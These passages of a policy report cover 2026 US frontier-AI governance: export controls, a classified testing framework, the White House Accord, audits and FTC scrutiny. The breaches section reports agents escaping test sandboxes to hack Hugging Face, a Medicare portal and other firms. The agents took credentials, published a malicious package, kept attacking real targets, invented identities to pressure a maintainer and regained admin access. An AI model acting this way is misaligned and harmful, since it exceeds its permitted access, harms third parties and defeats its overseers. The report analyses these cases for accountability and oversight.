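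Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting the models no longer required a licence. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

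According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought this of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the government kept the model offline until Anthropic had replaced them. The US government had also helped to red-team Fable's safeguards before launch, but other officials restricted the model three days after its release. So a company could give the government early access and still have no assurance that it could keep selling the model.

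### What is known of the August framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finished the framework. The official did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

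The White House planned to share the details of its framework only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It had not made the framework public by September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no public version seems to have come out since.

Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The definition sounds broader than the order, which covers only hacking, but the classified threshold may narrow it.

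The exclusion of open models is a serious gap. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so testing before release matters most for open models. The exclusion has a practical reason, which is that giving selected partners early access is of limited use if everyone else can download the model a few weeks later. Supporters of open models also fear that pre-release reviews would turn into restrictions on publishing them. The framework states that it does not restrict open models after release.

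During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on who could use them and detailed access logs. The review would involve various officials rather than a single office. The administration also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what the public will get, but leaves less time to fix any problems. The company may also have been using the model internally for months by then. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July happened during the companies' own tests, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent them.

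### Which models went through it

The White House announced no agreements after the August meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is therefore hard to tell who has joined, or whether a given model went through the new process or an older arrangement.

The best-documented cases came before the framework was ready. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on July 9, and that Google said on July 21 it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Semafor reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. The framework may therefore have formalised what the largest companies were already doing, in which case it would add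 little.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House in late July to discuss the tests and his company's upcoming models. Those probably included GPT-6 Astra, though the meeting doesn't show that the model later went through the classified tests. The White House's reported request to keep new models from British testers until after a US review suggests that reviews were taking place by September and that officials expected companies to wait for them.

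It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond.

### What needs to be secret

The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold. Publishing realistic hacking tests might also reveal weaknesses in American networks, or methods that the NSA uses against foreign ones.

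These reasons do not apply to most of the framework. Criminals would gain little from knowing how a company applies, how long a review lasts or who qualifies as a trusted partner. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself. The administration could therefore publish the procedure without declassifying anything. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision not to publish it "baffling".

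Smaller AI companies have a more practical complaint. Those not invited to the August meeting must decide whether to join a scheme they haven't seen, while their largest competitors already know the terms. Critics told Nolan (2026) that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced models would probably fall outside the scheme, which weakens the complaint for now. But a small company that expects to reach the frontier next year also has to plan its releases. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right called in September for the framework to be published.

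A secret threshold also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. Anthropic claimed that competitors' models could do everything described in Amazon's report, yet only Anthropic's models came under export controls. If the government had published even a general rule, outsiders could ask whether it was applying that rule consistently.

As a compromise, the government could publish the procedure, the criteria for trusted partners and a list of the models officials have tested, while keeping the test questions and detailed results classified. The Federation of American Scientists recommends part of this: that NIST write public criteria for trusted partners. The public still could not judge the quality of the tests, but it would know which models had been tested.

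### How voluntary is it?

A company that doesn't participate breaks no law and faces no penalty under the order. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, warn that it could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts and getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Ropes & Gray expects informal pressure and notes that voluntary schemes tend to become standards of care once enough companies join, as NIST's guidance could in negligence cases.

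These disadvantages are real, but they don't make the scheme compulsory. Governments routinely favour suppliers who cooperate, and a developer with mostly private customers could decide that government contracts aren't worth a month's delay.

Export controls are different because a company cannot decline them. The order's clause against mandatory licensing limits only what officials can do under section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore require a licence for Fable and Mythos without contradicting the order, even though Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days earlier. Such a requirement can amount to a recall for a company with customers around the world.

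The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commitments Anthropic published that day go further than the June order. Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in any area relevant to national security, not just hacking, as well as access to the safeguards. It also promised to set up dedicated teams for joint work with the government and to provide computing power for the government's tests. Anthropic made these promises while the government was keeping its best product off the market, so it is hard to call them entirely voluntary.

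Pressure may not explain all of Anthropic's commitments. The company had been sharing models with US testers since 2024, and it says the commitments combined existing work with new proposals. There is no public evidence that the government imposed the controls because Anthropic had refused to cooperate. The administration had been feuding with the company for months, so it might have treated other developers differently.

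OpenAI and Google gave the government early access to models within weeks of the Fable episode. They may have wanted to avoid something similar, but both already had testing agreements with CAISI and might have given access without any threat. A clearer test would be how the government responded if a leading developer openly refused early access and then released a model that was obviously very good at hacking.

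Joining is therefore legally voluntary, but a large developer that declines takes a risk it can't easily estimate, because the government can restrict a model without publishing the standard it used. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that officials used a transparent process set out in statute. Companies might find such a law easier to accept than a voluntary scheme backed by unpredictable export controls, even though the law would be mandatory, because they would know in advance what could get a model blocked.

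## The 2026 agent breaches as a test of voluntary disclosure

During company tests in the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' computer systems. All four companies had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, so the breaches are a rare chance to see how voluntary commitments work when a company has bad news to report about itself.

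### What the agents did

The largest breach was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in a test environment it had meant to seal off from the open internet. The agents found a way out, looked for answers to their test, and got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model the company used only internally, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

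In June OpenAI had asked another agent to research public medical spending. When the agent was denied some information on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, it hacked the portal to get it. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

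Anthropic's breaches happened because it told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, when the test environment, supplied by an outside firm called Irregular, was online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. It also reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, and that an internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it worked out that the target was not part of the test.

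The same fault at Irregular led to the breaches by Meta's and Google's models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into one company and changed its internal systems, according to a source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, in one case by guessing a password and in the other two by using credentials it found in public repositories (The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). Google says the model stopped each time.

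Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed six other cases of misbehaving agents.

### Dates and delays

Dates for the Medicare case are in Australian time.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told the victim | When the public learned | Who told the public first |
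|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 (Hugging Face had already detected it) | July 16 | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | The Australian government |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Earliest case in April | July 24 | July 27 (it reached two of the three) | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Meta, one company | Not public | By late July | Not public | August 5 | The Information, a technology news site |
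| Google, three companies | May | July | Date not public | September 18 | The Wall Street Journal |

The delay in the Medicare case was 83 days. The agent got in at around 4 or 5 a.m. local time on June 19, according to papers that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026), and OpenAI reported the breach on September 10. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 84 days, apparently because it counts from the American date, June 18, to the Australian date of the report. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, which it put down to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

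OpenAI then reported the breach at 2:42 a.m. Australian time, in an email to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at it about a day and a half later. The news took nine days to reach the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the public heard five days after that. Albanese had good reason to complain about OpenAI, but his own government was also slow. Its systems had not detected the break-in, a failure he said an investigation would examine (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

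Anthropic did no better than OpenAI on the time from break-in to notice. Its earliest case dates from April, so between 88 and 117 days passed before it contacted the victims. But Anthropic contacted the victims three days after it found the breaches, while OpenAI took at least 29 days. The time from discovery to notice is a fairer test of a company's willingness to disclose, because a company can't report a breach it doesn't know about.

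The first interval tests whether a company was looking for incidents. Anthropic missed the earliest of its three incidents for about three months. It began reviewing its records on July 23 and had found all three by the next day. In fairness, OpenAI had far more to search, since its review covered "billions" of evaluation and training runs, while Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs.

OpenAI had also missed several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. One of its teams noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same hacking test, but OpenAI says on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. After an outage in early July, the company fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but the agents got back on the internet the next day.

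Earlier, on May 26, agents in an unrelated experiment used credentials that six Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They also created a repository on the site. OpenAI published this three months later, on August 26. It is unclear when OpenAI told Hugging Face.

### How one disclosure led to others

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system but did not identify whose it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own link to the intrusion on July 20, after an alert about a different attack, on its own network, led its investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials.

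OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27 what it had found, and Irregular says it informed the affected developers in late July. Google and Meta therefore probably learned of their breaches at least partly because of Anthropic's search. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a wider review, which it also began after the Hugging Face incident.

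Without that first notice from a victim, several of these breaches might still be unknown. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. This is a strong argument for sharing information about incidents. It is also worrying, because the sequence started with a company that had made none of the commitments.

### Which promises the companies kept

Companies promised the White House only that they would "work toward" information-sharing, and their Seoul promise to assess risks applies during training only "as appropriate". Neither text sets a deadline for reporting accidents or mentions people harmed by them.

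Anthropic has the best claim to have kept the promise to share information. It warned Irregular, which served its competitors, and published enough detail for other developers to check for the same fault. OpenAI also handled the Hugging Face breach well once it understood what had happened, telling Hugging Face the same day and going public the day after. It had already reported the first serious flaw to the maker of the software its agents had exploited.

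The Medicare case comes closest to a breach of that promise. A government was the victim, and OpenAI held the information for at least four weeks before emailing a tip line. But a company that has agreed only to "work toward" sharing information can say it was doing so at its own pace.

Google says it notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew. If so, it probably kept the promise, which did not require it to tell the public. Meta has disclosed too little for anyone to judge. NPR reporter Huo Jingnan called its statement "very brief and vague" (Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*).

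The promises on risk assessment are harder to apply, because most of these breaches happened while companies were doing the testing they had promised. To measure how well a model can hack, a tester has to let it try, often with its safeguards reduced. All four companies were therefore keeping their promise to test for cyber risks, but several managed the risks of the tests badly. Anthropic concedes that careful checks of internet access, or live monitoring, could have exposed the problem earlier.

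The case against OpenAI is stronger, because it resumed testing despite warnings. That looks like a failure to manage a known risk during development. But the Seoul text is too loose to settle whether OpenAI broke its commitment, because it lets OpenAI decide what is "appropriate". OpenAI could argue that it restarted only after fixing the faults it knew about, and its own report says that the leaders of the response did not understand at the time how the agents were communicating.

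OpenAI (2026) also changed its description of its research model, first calling it a "pre-release model" and a week later an internal prototype "never intended for public release". This may just have corrected a careless phrase, but the difference matters because several of the 2023 promises apply only to models that a company releases. A developer's plans for a model can therefore determine whether those promises cover it, even though the plans are a poor guide to how dangerous the model is in the meantime. On July 19 a second internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

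### What government testers could have caught

Governments had examined some of the models involved. The UK institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cited the results in its July announcement and said the breach showed that these "theoretical capabilities" also applied in the real world. The institute had also received early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and had accurately warned about what such models could do.

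There is no public sign that any government had tested OpenAI's internal research model or Anthropic's. It is also unclear whether any had tested Opus 4.7, Muse Spark 1.1 or the version of Gemini that broke into the three companies. The US testing agreements announced in May cover new models before deployment, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). They do not obviously cover a model that a company never means to deploy. The June executive order has the same gap, since it ties the period of government access to a planned release. Anthropic has given British and American testers access during development, so earlier testing is possible, but the developer decides when to offer it.

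No government body detected any of the companies' breaches. Earlier access to the models would probably not have helped. A government evaluation measures what a model can do on the tester's computers, whereas these breaches depended on weaknesses in test environments that the companies or their contractors ran. To catch them, an outsider would have had to inspect those environments and read the logs while the tests were running. The published descriptions of the testing agreements mention no government right to do that.

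### The UK institute's own incident

The UK institute had a similar failure the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

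Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious incident, an agent tried to secretly insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

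The institute's security team noticed suspicious traffic on July 28 and shut down the runs within an hour. The institute told GitHub, the site where most of the activity took place, before it went public on August 4 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*). It disclosed the incident a week after discovering it, about as fast as Anthropic did, and no journalist had forced it to. But the alert came from general network security, because nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked.

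The unauthorised actions began four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, when the institute was still running powerful hacking agents with open internet access. The institute acknowledges that it was too slow to revisit that decision. Anthropic had stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, two days before the first of these actions, but did not say so publicly until July 30. It is not known whether Anthropic warned the institute privately. A warning in those two days would have been the kind of information-sharing that the White House commitments were meant to encourage.

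### How much credit the companies deserve

The companies disclosed a good deal that they could probably have kept secret. The victims of the intrusions by Anthropic's models had not noticed them, yet Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7 had continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. Australia might never have learned of the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not reported it. Even the most damaging press coverage of OpenAI drew on the company's own account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is based on OpenAI's 37-page technical report, published in August, which quotes its agents' reasoning at length. A reporting law would probably not have produced as much detail.

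The main criticisms of the companies are that they disclosed breaches late and tried to control what the public learned. In four of the five cases, someone other than the company told the public first. Meta confirmed its breach only after The Information had reported it (Fortune (2026)), and Google waited at least seven weeks, until The Wall Street Journal asked. OpenAI commissioned an outside review of the Hugging Face breach from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, but Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The review therefore left out the warnings in May and June, for which readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account. In August, a letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations for tests of frontier models.

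Some delay is reasonable, because announcing a break-in before the victim has repaired the flaw helps the next attacker. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready, so the last two weeks of silence in the Medicare case suited the government too. But these reasons only justify waiting to tell the public. The victim needs to know immediately because it has to do the repairs.

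Google instead said that its breaches did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped as soon as it recognised a real company (Willison, 2026). This argument is weak because Anthropic's internal model also stopped by itself, and Anthropic still reported the case. Developers and their customers also have an interest in knowing that a model guessed its way into a third party's system, whatever it did next.

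Overall, the record supports the critics more on timing and the companies more on substance. Anthropic did well on both. But OpenAI had already admitted to something worse, which gave Anthropic some protection from criticism, and nobody can know whether Anthropic would have published so quickly if it had been first.

There is also no way to tell how many breaches remain undisclosed. For now, a company that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches.

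## The 2026 White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, after a summer in which agents from four developers had broken into other organisations' systems. The accord is one page of text and a page of signatures, which Trump posted on his social media site (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

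Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the wording:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These internal controls cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
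2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

In a hacking test, for example, the staff running it would monitor the agents' network traffic, a second team would check that they were doing so, and an outside firm would check both teams. The directors would hear about any gaps. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that banks and listed companies already use similar arrangements, because managers should not be the only judges of their own controls.

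Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. By December the White House was listing SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their reasons are unclear, but both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks, so they were hardly opposed to voluntary promises in general. Leaders of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing, but this matters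 less because neither company is a leading model developer.

### The December deadlines

The Accord set no dates, but the White House announced some deadlines after the six companies met members of the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, on December 3. The last column of this table gives the verb that CNA (2026) used or quoted when reporting the White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies should have done | Wording |
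|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor | "agreed" |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed" |
| January 31, 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed" |
| January 31, 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance with the Accord | "will aim" |

A company with no minimum standards by February would therefore have broken a commitment, while one whose board committee first met in March would only have missed a target. The White House used the words "committed" and "will aim", but "agreed" is CNA's paraphrase, so it is less clear how firm the December deadlines are. The companies might also describe their obligations differently.

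Under these deadlines, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against, and its board committee can review compliance on the day those standards are due. The committee's first review may therefore include no audit findings. The auditor could spend January helping to write the standards, but it would then be auditing its own work.

CNA's report names no auditor, and it is unclear whether any of the six companies had already hired one for this purpose. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could mean an accounting firm, a security company or a research group such as METR.

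Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

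The force's main task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) also reported. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, the day after the companies' last deadlines. The Accord doesn't put the force or any other body in charge of compliance. Still, the administration has met the companies and announced dates, which is already more follow-up than the Biden White House arranged for the 2023 promises. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not explain how it would work.

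### Compared with the 2023 promises

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and independent experts before release | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Dangers | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; tool use; self-copying; bias | "Areas like" cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack or enter systems unintentionally |
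| Cooperation | "Work toward" sharing information with companies and governments | Regular meetings to set standards and best practices |
| Public reporting | A report on each significant new model | None |
| Security of model weights | Protection from theft, including an insider-threat programme | None |
| Rewards for outside reports | Bounties, contests or prizes | None |
| Labelling AI content | Watermarks or provenance data for audio and images | None |
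| Benefits and societal risks | Research and education | None |
| Oversight | None | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee |

The Accord is easier to check than the 2023 promises on how a company organises its safety work, because anyone can ask whether the company has a team, an auditor and a committee and expect a yes or no. It also covers more of a model's life, since it applies before public release and several of the 2023 promises do not. It would probably have covered OpenAI's internal research model during training, and its clause on hacking describes what that model did at Hugging Face.

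The Accord's most serious omission is public reporting, which outsiders relied on to judge whether companies had kept their other promises. The Accord also leaves out the security of model weights, the promise on which companies scored worst in the study by Wang and colleagues. Its controls address hacking by a model, not theft of the model's weights.

The Accord does not cancel the 2023 promises, which expire only when regulations replace them. The Accord has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop if a company can't keep a severe risk below its threshold. If an auditor found a serious fault the day before a launch, the company would have to get it fixed, but the Accord sets no deadline for the fix and does not require the company to delay the launch.

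The text as quoted does not specify which models count as "frontier" models, whether a company's controls extend to its contractors, or what makes an auditor or a board committee independent. The definition of independence could matter at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and so can decide who sits on the board.

### What makes an audit informative

An audit can examine whether a control's design would prevent a danger and whether the control has worked as designed. Under the Accord, auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", which clearly covers only the second. A company with a weak control that worked as designed could therefore get a clean report, as Responsible Care's members could under outside certification.

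Suppose a developer has a rule that agents in hacking tests can't reach the open internet, and that if one does, staff must stop the run within 15 minutes. Suppose also that the company ran 2,000 such tests in the last three months.

An auditor who sees just the company's written rule and firewall settings learns only that the control exists. To find out whether it worked, the auditor needs a complete list of the tests, preferably compiled from records of computer use, since the safety team's list may leave some out. The auditor also needs the network logs for every run, the alerts, and a record of how staff responded to each alert. The auditor could then plant a harmless program that tries to contact an outside server, without warning the staff on duty, and time their response.

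Suppose the auditor finds in the logs that agents reached the internet in nine runs, all in test environments from the same contractor. The monitoring system raised an alert in six. Staff stopped two of those runs in time and dismissed the other four alerts as normal activity. The auditor could report that the control had failed in this contractor's environments, that monitoring had missed a third of the failures, and that staff needed clearer instructions on when to stop a run. It could also set a date for a new test. If the auditor reported only that the company "has implemented controls on network access", the statement would be true but would not help anyone decide whether to trust those controls.

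Auditors often examine a sample, which would work badly here because a random sample of 60 of the 2,000 runs would have about a 76% chance of missing all nine failures. Sampling is fine for estimating how often staff forget to sign a form. But a single escaped agent can break into a real company, so the auditor should search the logs of every run, which software can do.

The auditor also needs to choose what it examines. The Accord does not prevent a company from narrowing an audit's scope, as OpenAI reportedly did for the outside review of the Hugging Face breach.

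The Accord also does not create a shared, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Its auditing system partly resembles financial auditing, which has much stronger rules. A listed American company pays its own auditor, but the law restricts which other services the auditor can sell it, regulators inspect audit firms, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. Under the Accord, the auditor's reports go to the board committee, which at least stops managers from keeping bad news to themselves, but no one has to publish them.

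Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who audits the auditors. The gap in oversight is a "giant loophole", according to the headline of her article, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit if companies had to use accredited firms, but the question is a good one. Two auditors could examine the same control and reach opposite conclusions, and outsiders would have no common standard for deciding which was right. States have begun to fill this gap, with a process for validating AI auditors in California and safety audits in Illinois.

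### The argument over self-policing

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. National Law Review gives a more practical reason for this approach. Developers know things about their systems that regulators don't, and rules that prescribed every technical safeguard could soon be out of date. Under the Accord, a company can change its controls as its models change, while the auditor and the board keep checking those controls.

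*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, pointed to companies' existing legal liability. Liability gives a company a reason to avoid harm that victims can trace to it. It is less useful when victims don't notice a breach, as two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not, or when the damage is more than the company could pay. The audits might make liability more effective, because a company that ignored an auditor's warning would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. But that also gives companies a reason to prefer vague audit reports.

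Safety advocates object that "morally binding" does not mean enforceable. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency. This would address one of the Accord's main weaknesses, since officials would learn about a serious finding even if the board did nothing. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the agreement "a recipe for disaster".

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an unsigned newsletter article, argues that the Accord required nothing new, because every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. It also notes that the companies had publicly asked for more in September, when Amodei called for evaluators embedded in AI companies. The first claim goes too far, because an outside evaluation of one model is much narrower than a continuing audit of a company's controls. Of the 12 companies whose frameworks SaferAI graded,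 only G42, which has not signed the Accord, had promised annual external audits. The auditor requirement is therefore the part most likely to change what the six signatories do, if they choose auditors willing to criticise them.

AI Central also objects to the signatories' acceptance that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the six would already comply, while smaller developers would have to pay for new teams and audits. That is a real risk, though Congress could exempt small developers or apply the rules only to very capable models. Zuckerberg presented the Accord as a first step the whole industry could agree to, telling reporters that "this is a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

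### Can competitors set safety standards together?

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies in many industries write technical standards together, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. Courts are much less tolerant of competitors who agree to limit output.

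A lawsuit filed on September 18, before the Accord, shows how this could become a problem. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, making the subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their main evidence is that Amodei published an essay on September 12 calling for a coordinated slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

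The plaintiffs have a useful precedent in a 1978 Supreme Court ruling that rejected an engineering society's defence of its ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court would not accept that competition itself was unreasonable. The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement, and several executives publicly endorsing the same essay is weaker evidence of one than a signed contract.

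The Accord is a signed agreement, but its contents are easier to defend on competition grounds. A standard for monitoring agents' internet access would make testing safer without stopping anyone from competing. A rule limiting each signatory to one major model release a year would restrict output directly. A shared requirement for a 60-day audit before every release would fall between the two, because it would improve safety but slow every signatory down.

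Trump's signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials could promise not to prosecute, but customers could still sue unless Congress changed the law. Antitrust risk also makes it harder for the six to discipline one another, since jointly punishing a signatory that skipped its audit could look like a boycott of a competitor.

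The companies can't count on the administration's support either. Ferguson helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, but he also chairs the FTC, which enforces antitrust law. According to AI Central, he has publicly described the leading developers' safety campaign as a strategy to keep out competitors.

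## Turning promises into legal duties

The FTC can act on some broken safety promises without any new AI law, because the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the commission's usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company made the statement voluntarily. The commission has brought many such cases over privacy policies, which are also promises that companies wrote themselves.

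Deception law works best on specific claims made to customers, but companies made many of their safety promises to governments, in vague terms. If a developer tells customers that it tests its agents in sealed environments while its engineers know that agents keep getting out, a regulator can show that the claim is false. A promise to "work toward" sharing information is much harder to disprove, and few customers have heard of it.

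### The FTC's inquiry

On September 30, 2026, a senior FTC official confirmed that the commission was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC had already filed a complaint with the commission about OpenAI's practices, *In re OpenAI* (2024).

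On October 14 the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. A person familiar with the inquiry told Axios that each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The person also said the commission planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to make executives testify. The request for marketing material suggests that officials want to compare what the companies said with what they did.

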